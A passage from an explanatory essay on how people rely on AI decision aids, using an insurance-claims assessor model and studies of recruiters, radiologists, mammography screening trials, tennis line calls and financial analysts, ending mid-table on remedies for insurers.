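If she behaves as in the third row, she makes 20 fewer correct decisions than she could at best. Even if she had chosen perfectly which advice to follow, relying on the AI 70% of the time would have limited her to 72 correct decisions, so 8 of the 20 come from relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The remaining 12 are discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Warning her to trust the AI less might not help. If she cut her reliance to the ideal 50% but chose the cases at random, she would get only 50 right.

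Researchers more often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this definition can lead to contradictions. Researchers may find that people lose mostly by accepting wrong advice, and so blame over-reliance, even though those people would have done better by following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in all three that the original interpretations had missed.

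The radiologists' results look partly like a discrimination problem, since the radiologists moved towards the AI's answer when they should not have as well as when they should. The method would need changing for a divided task, because an assessor who finds a false account after the AI has passed the documents is not disagreeing with the AI, and her refusal of the claim doesn't show how much she relies on it. It would be better to ask how sure she is of each input before and after she sees the AI's report.

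### From the checked input to the unchecked one

Such a test could also show whether success on the documents makes her too confident about the account. The closest evidence comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy for each task. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

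Their confidence in the AI carried over between tasks, so that a person who finished one task 10 points more confident than another person typically began the next 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to start afresh with each task instead. But if people don't know how good an AI is at a new task, its record on other tasks may be a reasonable basis for a first guess. Carrying over about a third of the difference is a mistake only if performance on one task predicts performance on another less strongly than that.

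People were also slow to correct these first guesses, revising them at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that this average combines two kinds of response. After 67.3% of rounds, people reported exactly the same belief as before. When they did report a change, it was about 95% of the size that Bayes' rule gives. The second figure leaves out every round in which people failed to respond, so it doesn't show that they reason almost perfectly once they notice something. People may also have made some small changes in belief that they didn't bother to enter. Still, an assessor who behaved this way would keep the same checking routine through most of the AI's successes and failures, and then change it abruptly.

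For the assessor, a good record on documents might make her trust the next document check more, and that is sensible. It would be a different matter to treat a pass as a sign that the account is true, because the AI has not examined the account. Whether she would be wrong to do so depends on how the two inputs are related. Both columns of numbers below are consistent with case B:

| Out of 100 claims | Inputs unrelated | Inputs related |
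|---|---|---|
| Documents pass, account holds up | 40 | 40 |
| Documents pass, account is false | 10 | 10 |
| Documents fail, account would have held up | 40 | 10 |
| Documents fail, account is false | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that the account holds up, before the report | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the account holds up, after a pass | 80% | 80% |

An invoice that passes the AI's check should make the assessor considerably more confident in the claimant's account if people who forge invoices also tend to invent stories, but it should not change her view of the account at all if the two are unrelated. Before an insurer criticises its assessors for treating a clean invoice as evidence for the account, it needs to know how often false accounts come with genuine documents and how often with forged ones.

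The radiology experiment hints that people may make the opposite mistake. A patient's X-ray can show several conditions, and evidence about one can also be evidence about another. But in the model that best described the radiologists' beliefs, they considered each condition separately. If an assessor does the same when the inputs are related, a pass will raise her confidence in the account less than it should, and she will make phone calls that are no longer worth the effort.

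## Whether people work more or less on what the machine left

The four views differ on what happens to the assessor's total effort, her effort on the account and her accuracy in judging it. Many studies combine these quantities or measure only total effort. Averages over all claims can also hide what happens on the claims that pass.

Suppose an assessor working alone spends four minutes on the documents and six on the account. With the AI, she skips the documents, refuses every claim that fails the AI's check, and spends eight minutes on the account in every claim that passes. If half of all claims pass, her average time per claim falls from ten minutes to four. Her average time on accounts also falls, from six minutes per claim to four, although she spends a third longer on every account that could affect her decision. A fair comparison would include only claims with documents in order,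 and would measure how well she judges the same accounts with and without the AI.

The views then make these predictions:

| View | Total effort | Effort on the account after a pass | Accuracy on the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rations attention sensibly | Falls or rises, depending on λ and the odds | More in case A than in case B | At least the level at which she normally stops looking |
| Her saved effort harms others | The same | The same, but may stop abruptly if looking is all or nothing | Can fall |
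| Her monitoring lapses | Falls, or stays level while her attention drifts | Less in both cases | Falls |
| She misweighs the pass | Depends on the mistake | Too little if she trusts the pass too much. If she trusts it too little, too little in case A and too much in case B | Falls if she trusts the pass too much |

The first two views describe the same person and differ mainly over whether anyone else has reason to complain, so it is hard to tell them apart by how much effort that person makes.

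### Sharing a tracking task with a computer

The closest laboratory match to a divided task is Wahn and colleagues' object-tracking experiment, in which people chose how many moving targets to follow and left the rest to a computer. The experiment had two groups of 26 students. The computer made no mistakes with either group, but the researchers told only the second group that it was error-free.

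| | Targets chosen, alone | Targets chosen, with computer | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about the computer's accuracy | 3.42 | 2.68 | 94% | 97% |
| Told that it was flawless | 3.35 | 2.19 | 93% | 97% |

Across both groups, students tracked fewer targets with the computer (about 2.4) than alone (about 3.4), and they made about half as many errors on each target they tracked. The drop in errors doesn't show that they tried harder, because fewer targets are easier to follow and they may have kept the easiest ones. Everyone worked alone first, but practice and fatigue are unlikely to explain these changes. In an earlier experiment, 32 people did 100 rounds of the same task without the computer's help, and neither the number of targets they chose nor their accuracy changed significantly.

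The students who knew that the computer was flawless left more to it, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The data are too weak to show that people ignore such information. They favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by only 1.27 to 1, and reliably detecting a difference of the size observed would take about 80 people in each group.

Oddly, the second group still tracked some targets themselves. The computer would have followed all six perfectly, so a student who found tracking tiring had good reason to leave them all to it. Perhaps they were bored, or felt they should do something for their pay.

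Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, tested these explanations by giving 78 new students an optional second task. If a student handed all six targets to the algorithm in a round, she could solve a mental rotation puzzle on paper. For two of the three groups, each correct answer earned 10 cents, but a student who used this option would lose €5 of her €15 pay if overall tracking accuracy fell below 90%.

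Students handed over the whole task in 51% of rounds when they didn't know how accurate the computer was, and in 82% when they knew it was flawless. A third group, who also knew it was flawless but earned nothing for the puzzles, did so in 57%. Information about the computer therefore had a clear effect this time, but when Wahn and Schmitz combined these results with the earlier ones, that effect did not differ significantly between students with puzzles and students without. The effect may also have been present in the earlier groups, which were too small to reveal it.

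Having a puzzle to do explained 28% of the variation in how much students handed over, compared with 8% for information about the computer. Even without pay, students with puzzles handed over 68% of their usual tracking load, 32 percentage points more than students without puzzles in the earlier experiment. The two groups came from separate studies, so other differences between the students could have contributed.

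Sensible rationing of attention can explain part of this, because a puzzle gives people a better use for it than tracking. It does not so easily explain why students solved puzzles for no reward, or tracked targets that a flawless computer would have tracked for them. People with nothing else to do may not feel that they give anything up by concentrating on a task. An assessor with a queue of claims has other work to do, so an experiment with a single task could underestimate how much she would reduce her effort.

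### Attention freed for something else

If the AI saves the assessor from reading invoices, she may have more attention for the account. There is some evidence that people shift attention between tasks in this way.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2023), in *Mutual interplay between cognitive offloading and secondary task performance*, asked 172 people to copy a pattern of 12 coloured squares on a tablet. They could see only the original or their copy at any one time, so they had to memorise several squares at a time or keep going back to look. The researchers counted going back as offloading, and half of the participants faced a two-second delay when they did it. Half of the participants also listened to a series of letters while they copied, and pressed a pedal whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier.

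Among the 86 people who had to respond to the letters, those with no delay went back to the original more often and were better at spotting matches, though no faster. The result held when the researchers left out letters heard during the delays, so the distraction of waiting for the original to appear probably doesn't explain it. There was no sign that the individuals who went back most did best with the letters. Participants had to do both tasks, so the experiment shows that saved attention can improve other work, but not whether people would choose to use it that way.

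Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found a similar effect in 2015 for tasks that people do one after another. People remembered a new list of words better if they had saved the previous list on a computer. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, Storm attributes this to people shifting mental resources from holding on to the old list to learning the new one. The project's three experiments also examined what happens when the computer is unreliable and when the lists vary in length, according to UC Santa Cruz's *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* (2015).

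Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020), in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, later replicated the saving effect across three experiments and extended it from words to movements. In their third experiment, people were worse at recalling the words they had saved. They attribute the benefit to at least two causes: people learn the new material better, and the old material interferes less when they try to recall the new. Less interference may not help an assessor much, because she is unlikely to confuse an invoice with a phone call.

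Storing something doesn't always free attention, though. In seven experiments, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (*Digital amnesia*, 2026) had 892 students look at artworks and take screenshots of some. The students had poorer memory for the artworks they captured, but they did not consistently do better at remembering later images or at arithmetic afterwards. An earlier experiment by Runge and others had found that people did better at arithmetic after saving a list of words. The results may differ because people in the saving experiments were trying to memorise the words, whereas most of the students taking screenshots weren't trying to memorise anything and so had little effort to redirect. By the same reasoning, an AI document check would free little attention if the assessor had only ever glanced at the invoices.

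### Free information before and after the choice to look

The effect of free information also depends on when it arrives. Diego Aycinena, Alexander Elbittar and two colleagues tested this in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, with 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. Each student guessed whether a jar was red or blue. The colours were equally likely, and 60 of the 100 balls in the jar matched its colour. Every student saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per ball that varied at random between 0 and 100. A correct guess earned 700 more than a wrong one.

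The researchers varied how many of the free balls a student saw before deciding whether to buy. The value of the first bought ball follows from Bayes' rule:

| Free balls already seen | Free balls still to come | Belief in the likelier colour | Value of the first ball bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of one colour, one of the other | 0 | 69% | 0 |
| Two of one colour | 2 | 69% | 15.5 |
| Two of each colour | 0 | 50% | 70 |
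| One of each colour | 2 | 50% | 33.6 |
| None | 4 | 50% | 24.2 |

A student who has seen three red balls and one blue will guess red. Buying just one more ball is pointless, because even a blue one wouldn't change her guess. If she has instead seen two red balls and will get two more for free, she is equally sure of red, but buying one ball could help. There is a 22% chance that both free balls will be blue, leaving a tie that the bought ball would break.

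An undecided student is in the opposite position. If no free balls are to come, the first ball she buys raises her chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60%. If free balls are still to come, they will give her much of that improvement anyway, so she has less reason to buy her own.

Students who leaned towards one colour bought at least one ball in 53.5% of rounds when two free balls were still to come, and in 34.5% when none were. When the same students tried every arrangement, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. Students who leaned towards one colour also bought more balls on average with free balls to come, though the evidence for that is weaker. When the balls students had seen were evenly split, or they had seen none, the promise of free balls made them less likely to buy.

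For a student who had seen three balls of one colour and one of the other, buying five more was worth only about 30, so it made sense only at prices up to about 6 per ball. In theory, students should therefore have bought balls in around 6% of rounds, but they did so in about a third. The extra balls they bought because more free ones were coming did not make their guesses significantly more accurate.

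Timing can matter in a similar way for the assessor, although her two inputs are separate and the balls in this experiment are all evidence about the same question. Suppose the inputs in case A are unrelated, so half of all accounts hold up, and she has no time to read the documents herself. Without a document check, phoning the claimant is useless, because even a perfectly convincing account would leave the claim only 50% likely to be good. If she knows the AI's report will arrive before she has to decide, the call becomes worthwhile. At λ = 1, she should keep looking into the account until she is 62% sure about it.

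The assessor would do better to wait for the result of the document check if she can. She would then investigate claims that passed until she was 73% sure, and would not investigate claims that failed. An insurer with a slow document check could therefore have its assessors making brief, often pointless enquiries on every claim instead of thorough ones on the claims where they matter.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

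*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known evidence that good AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He knew the right answers because the applications came from people who had taken an international skills test. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with an AI knew which kind they had, and they received feedback on the first 12 applications so that they could get used to it.

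The results below cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, with adjustments for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time than recruiters with the worse one, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference of 1.4 seconds between those last two groups could easily be chance. The worse AI made people take about 50% longer, and that is the result that needs explaining. Recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed. So those with the worse AI seem to have opened about the same information but spent longer on it, or on deciding whether to believe the AI.

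None of the four views predicted exactly this result. In the rational model, a recruiter who starts at 50:50 should look less with a 75% AI than with none, because the AI has already removed some of her uncertainty. She might look more if she expected most candidates to fall short, since a favourable recommendation would then leave her less sure, as a pass does in case A. A lapse of monitoring could explain why people spent less time with the better AI than with the worse one, but not why they spent as long with the better AI as without any. People may also have needed time to settle disagreements with the AI. The 75% AI was about as good as the recruiters, so when the two disagreed, it wasn't obvious which was right.

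Dell'Acqua's more striking conclusion, that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI, has weaker evidence. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and far from statistically significant. On a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, the difference is borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions recruiters received for the two AIs differed only in a few words and one number. Collins is more optimistic about the result for time, and points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI.

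The recruiters with the near-perfect AI support this last point. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time, but they were right only about 85% of the time, which looks much more like giving the AI's advice too little weight than like inattention.

The AI judged whole candidates, so these findings concern how people use a second opinion, rather than how hard they work on what the AI left unchecked. The same is true of the fact-checking experiment, in which confident predictions slightly reduced people's effort.

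### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking can show how people divide their time within a task, which can't be seen from the total time alone. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read them with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

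The radiologists' average reading time was 29.4 seconds without the AI and 30.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Where they looked changed more. With the AI, they looked at the region around the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that radiologists "examined the images less comprehensively" with the AI. The radiologists also got better at telling women with cancer from women without it. The chance that they rated a randomly chosen woman from the first group as more suspicious than one from the second rose from 93% to 97%.

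This is a clear example of attention shifting while total effort stays the same, but the AI had checked the whole image, including the rest of the breast. It found those areas less suspicious, so looking at them less may have been sensible.

A smaller experiment found the opposite change in coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around possible nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner but took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They may have used the time saved finding the nodule to check everything else. But the readings with boxes always came first, so familiarity with the images or the task may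 also have made the radiologists quicker the second time.

The main analysis of eye movements leaves out the X-rays where the boxes were wrong, which would best show what happens to the parts a machine hasn't marked. The accuracy figures include 12 X-rays that contained a nodule but had no box. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules in the session without boxes and only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes, one going from 7 to 8 and the other from 5 to 7. An average over the three would not describe any of them. Matsumoto and colleagues call this a pilot study, and three people can't show what radiologists typically do.

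Gaze is also an imperfect measure of attention, since people in the circuit-board experiment seem to have uncovered defects without noticing them.

### A direct test of the two-input decision

None of these experiments gives people the answer to one input and then measures how they examine a second input that only they can check. Such an experiment would not be difficult to design.

Participants would judge insurance claims on a screen with the documents on one side and the claimant's account on the other. Both would be blurred except near the mouse, as in the circuit-board experiment, so that the software could record when people inspected each input. In some rounds, people would check both inputs themselves. In others, an AI would first give them a correct pass or fail on the documents, which they could still open. The odds would match case A in some blocks and case B in others, and the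 researchers would vary time pressure by changing how many paid claims were waiting.

For claims that pass, the rational model predicts how much uncertainty people should remove by examining the account:

| λ | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0 |

The pattern of effects matters more than their sizes, which depend on entropy costs. If people ration their effort sensibly, they should examine accounts more in case A than in case B at every level of pressure. The clearest test is case A at λ = 1, where the AI should lead people to open accounts they would otherwise have left unread. If inspection fell there as well as in case B, that would be evidence against sensible rationing.

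Inspection times alone could not identify a lapse in monitoring. The researchers could plant contradictions in some accounts and check whether people who had read the relevant lines noticed them. They would also need a comparison group who were told as a fact that the documents were in order, with no mention of a machine, so that they had exactly the same information as people who saw a pass. If the comparison group spent as long on the accounts but caught more contradictions, the machine's involvement would be the likely cause.

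To detect misweighing, the researchers could sometimes ask people, after the AI's report but before they opened the account, how likely the claim was to be good. After a pass, they would compare the answers with the correct probabilities, which are 50% in case A and 80% in case B. Time spent on accounts after a fail would also be a sign that people doubted the AI.

A second version could replace the blurred account with a phone call of fixed length, which people would have to hear in full or skip. Under the rational model, accuracy can fall in this version but not in the first, so comparing the two would show whether saved effort harms others because enquiries are all-or-nothing. Each participant should work under every condition, in varying order, because people differ so much in how they ration attention that comparing small separate groups could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

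## Which errors become more common

In the two-state model, a flawless AI can make the assessor more accurate overall while increasing false positives, though it never increases false negatives. These totals hide a larger change, which shows up only in a breakdown by the input at fault. For case B at λ = 1, the model gives:

| Errors per 100 claims, case B | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pays although the documents are bad | 6.4 | 0 |
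| Pays although the account is false (documents genuine) | 1.3 | 10 |
| Refuses a good claim | 19.3 | 0 |

The first column assumes, as the model does, that an assessor working alone is equally likely to pay any bad claim. Total false positives rise only from 7.6 to 10, but the assessor goes from paying one in eight claims with genuine documents and a false account to paying all of them.

A lapse in monitoring would also cause more errors about the account, so a rise in those errors doesn't show which view is right. Case A is more useful for telling the views apart. At λ = 1, an assessor who rations her attention sensibly pays about 27% of the false accounts that come with genuine documents and refuses about 27% of the true ones. If she relied on the pass instead of looking for herself, she would pay them all, true or false. If she gave the pass the wrong weight, she could err in either direction.

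Other fields use the same error labels for different things. In breast screening, a low AI score almost rules out cancer, much as bad documents rule out a good claim. Cancer therefore corresponds to a good claim, and recalling a woman for more tests corresponds to paying. This keeps the usual medical labels, but it changes where a missed problem belongs:

| Decision | False positive | False negative | A missed problem is a |
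|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | Paying a bad claim | Refusing a good claim | False positive |
| Breast screening | Recalling a healthy woman | Missing a cancer | False negative |
| Tennis line call | Calling an out ball in | Calling an in ball out | False positive |

In screening, the two-state model predicts fewer missed cancers, while the monitoring view predicts more misses among cancers the software leaves unmarked. Both can happen at once if the software is imperfect. Suppose it marks 80 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would find 60 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20. With the marks, she finds 74 of the marked cancers and 8 of the unmarked ones. Her misses among unmarked cancers rise from 5 to 12, but her total misses fall from 25 to 18. She might sensibly accept that tradeoff, though the women with unmarked cancers would be worse off.

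### Software that marked mammograms

Screening radiologists look through large numbers of images, of which fewer than 1% show cancer. *Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers had left some sign on the earlier films. The radiologist had either failed to find the abnormality or seen it and dismissed it.

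Computer-aided detection software searches the whole image and marks suspicious areas, leaving the radiologist to judge them and find anything it missed. In experiments, the software helped when it was accurate. Patterson and Kunar (2024) report in *The message matters* that when it failed, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. They call this over-reliance, but note that a conspicuous mark also captures attention and covers some of the tissue. A radiologist could therefore miss an unmarked cancer without deciding to trust the software.

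Marks could also raise false alarms without helping much. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* tested radiologists on old mammograms from women whose cancers were found later. When the old mammogram showed only minimal signs of cancer, the software raised detection from 22.3% to 30.7%, but also raised recalls of women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. Recalling extra women at random would have caught almost as many of these cancers. The software had marked something in 82% of the cancer-free cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

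Results in routine practice were also disappointing. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a study of clinics that adopted such software. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though this difference could be due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise, and other studies found more false positives.

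### Recent reader studies

Software has improved since then, but people still don't use its output perfectly. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation of pulmonary abnormalities* tested doctors on chest X-rays. The software found 42 of the 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of the 20 obscure ones. When it pointed out lesions that doctors had first missed, they accepted 74% of the distinct ones and 55% of the obscure ones. Many of the remaining misses therefore came from doctors rejecting correct advice, which looks like misweighing.

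The software missed 13 lesions, 12 of which were found by at least one doctor. With about a dozen doctors looking, it is easy for at least one to find a lesion, so this doesn't show whether the software's failure to mark a lesion made any individual doctor less likely to find it. Matsumoto and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without boxes, but they had too few radiologists and X-rays to answer this.

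Wrong advice can have a much larger effect than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw an AI's suggestion while rating mammograms. They gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience. These figures compare good and bad advice, and don't show how accurate the radiologists were without any.

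### The Swedish screening trial

Reader studies usually include far more disease than doctors meet in practice. The Swedish MASAI trial instead randomly assigned about 106,000 women in a national screening programme to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

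| AI score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on any marks. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

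Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the scores to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. This is close to the rational model, in which the AI's report changes what a person expects before they start looking. But a radiologist who expects one cancer in 5,000 images may miss the rare cancer that has a low score.

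*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports them after two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

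| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This result is consistent with the two-state model but hard to reconcile with a serious lapse of monitoring.

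Sensitivity can improve without a reduction in missed cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4%, because the AI group had more known cancers in total. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or in some cases never. Finding a cancer early can still matter a great deal, and most of the extra ones were small and invasive.

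Detection did not improve for some kinds of cancer. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity for in situ cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. Radiologists in the AI group also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. This difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite evidence that the AI does not tend to give these cancers low scores.

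Radiologists showed little sign of simply obeying the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But this recall rate doesn't show how carefully they read the low-scoring images, and nobody measured how long they spent on each one.

The symptoms that women in the trial sometimes report, such as a lump, are also something like an unchecked input, because the AI doesn't consider them. Radiologists recall women with symptoms if the mammogram can't safely be called normal. They recalled 169 women because of symptoms in the AI group and 180 in the standard group. This suggests that radiologists did not start ignoring symptoms, but the trial's reports don't give separate error rates for these women.

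Results elsewhere depend partly on what the AI replaces. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's programme adopted AI, it found more cancers (8.2 per 1,000 women, up from 7.0) and had fewer false positives (1.63%, down from 2.39%). In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer false alarms when AI was used. Neither comparison was randomised. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI assistance in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

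### When the machine checks afterwards

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis officials, who made their calls before seeing the result from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that works out where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and the crowd saw it overturned if Hawk-Eye's result differed. Hawk-Eye had recorded landing points at some tournaments before players could challenge, so the researchers could compare the officials' own mistakes in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

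| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review, first call | With review, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out balls called in (false positives) | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In balls called out (false negatives) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Error rates changed most near the line. After adjustment for differences between shots and matches, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm out. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm in.

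The two-state model predicts more false positives and fewer false negatives after a pass, but here that pattern must have another cause, because the officials had no information from Hawk-Eye about the ball they were judging. Review changed the consequences of each mistake. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and reversing it leaves the umpire to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument. Almog and colleagues think officials leaned towards "in" to avoid this. In the model, the changed consequences correspond to a change in the relative value of the two correct decisions, which also moves the belief thresholds.

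Within 100 mm of the line, the adjusted error rate of officials' first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with Hawk-Eye review, though that could be chance. The rate should have risen if officials had treated Hawk-Eye as a safety net. It did rise for serves within 20 mm of the line, by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the shift towards "in" calls is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison is limited to tournaments observed both with and without review.

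### When the machine supplies more to read

In the other studies, the machine gives a verdict or a mark, which takes little time to read. An AI can give financial analysts much more material. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines what happened after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform in December 2023. The AI finds data, answers questions and draws charts, leaving the analyst to check the material, weigh it and forecast a company's earnings.

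Xue and colleagues compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the change, using 46,853 observations. The FactSet reports came to draw on 26% more sources and appeared sooner after earnings announcements. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts, by 0.157 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among analysts with less attention to spare:

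| Change in relative accuracy | Less attention to spare | More attention to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed (many or few) | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Size of team (small or large) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts revised that day (several or one) | −0.205 | −0.066 |

The statistical evidence for a difference is weaker for team size and busy days than for the number of companies.

This result conflicts with the basic rational model, in which the AI's report takes no effort to read and never lowers accuracy. It fits better with Chen and colleagues' extension, in which reading the report takes effort and easier access to information can make decisions worse. Misweighing could also explain the result. The FactSet reports contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But multiplying the two estimated effects gives a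 loss of only 0.004 standard deviations, less than 3% of the decline, so such conflict can't be the main explanation.

Xue and colleagues also trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company data and recent forecasts. Its accuracy didn't decline, which suggests that the information was still good and that the analysts had trouble using it. However, the signals came from finished reports, so the analysts had already decided what to include. The researchers also inferred AI use from citations of FactSet, so they couldn't tell which analysts had used the AI or what output they had received.

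A forecast's error is its distance from the true figure, so it can't be classed as a false positive or a false negative. That distance can't show whether an analyst accepted a wrong number from the AI or neglected something the AI hadn't covered, such as a conversation with the company's managers.

### Errors on the part the machine left

These studies differ in how much they reveal about the work that remained for people:

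| Study | What the machine covered | What it left to people | Separate errors for that part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments summarised by Patterson and Kunar | The whole mammogram | Judging marks and finding unmarked cancers | Yes, for cases where the software failed |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | The whole chest X-ray | Judging boxes and finding nodules without one | Yes, but for only 12 X-rays |
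| Swedish trial | The whole mammogram, and how many radiologists read it | The decision to recall, and any symptoms | No |
| Almog and colleagues | Calls that players challenged | The first call on every ball | Yes, before and after correction |
| Xue and colleagues | Finding and presenting information | Checking it, weighing it and forecasting | No |

False negatives fell, as predicted, in tennis and, less certainly, in the Swedish trial. False positives rose in tennis and with the early mammogram software, but not in Sweden. The experiments where the software failed give the best support for the monitoring view's prediction. But the software had examined and passed the areas it left unmarked, whereas the assessor's AI has never examined the account. Missing an unmarked cancer is therefore more like overlooking a forged invoice than like believing a false story.

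Settling this requires error rates for each input, with and without the AI. The Swedish team is already collecting similar data. Lång told Allegretto that they are running the AI on mammograms from the standard group to compare radiologists' errors on low-risk and high-risk images in both groups. If low-scoring cancers turned up later more often in the AI group, the cause would be the reassuring score or having one radiologist instead of two, but the comparison couldn't separate these. There will also be few cases to compare once the 175 interval cancers are divided by group and score.

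Hiding the AI's score from some radiologists would help, because the score then can't make them less careful about a particular image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could only add cases for joint review.

An insurer could get the figures by reinvestigating a random sample of claims, both paid and refused, from assessors working with and without the AI. For each claim, the investigators would record whether the documents were genuine and whether the account was true. The sample has to include refused claims that failed the document check, because the AI's rejection of a genuine invoice seldom shows up in ordinary records. It also has to be fairly large, because in case B only 10 claims in 100 combine genuine documents with a false account.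 An audit of 1,000 claims would contain about 100 of them.

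## Whether to change the display, the task or the incentives

Suppose an insurer reinvestigates a sample of claims and finds that its assessors pay more false accounts than they did before the AI arrived. What it should do next depends on the cause:

| Why the assessor pays more false accounts | What the insurer could try | What would probably do little |
|---|---|---|
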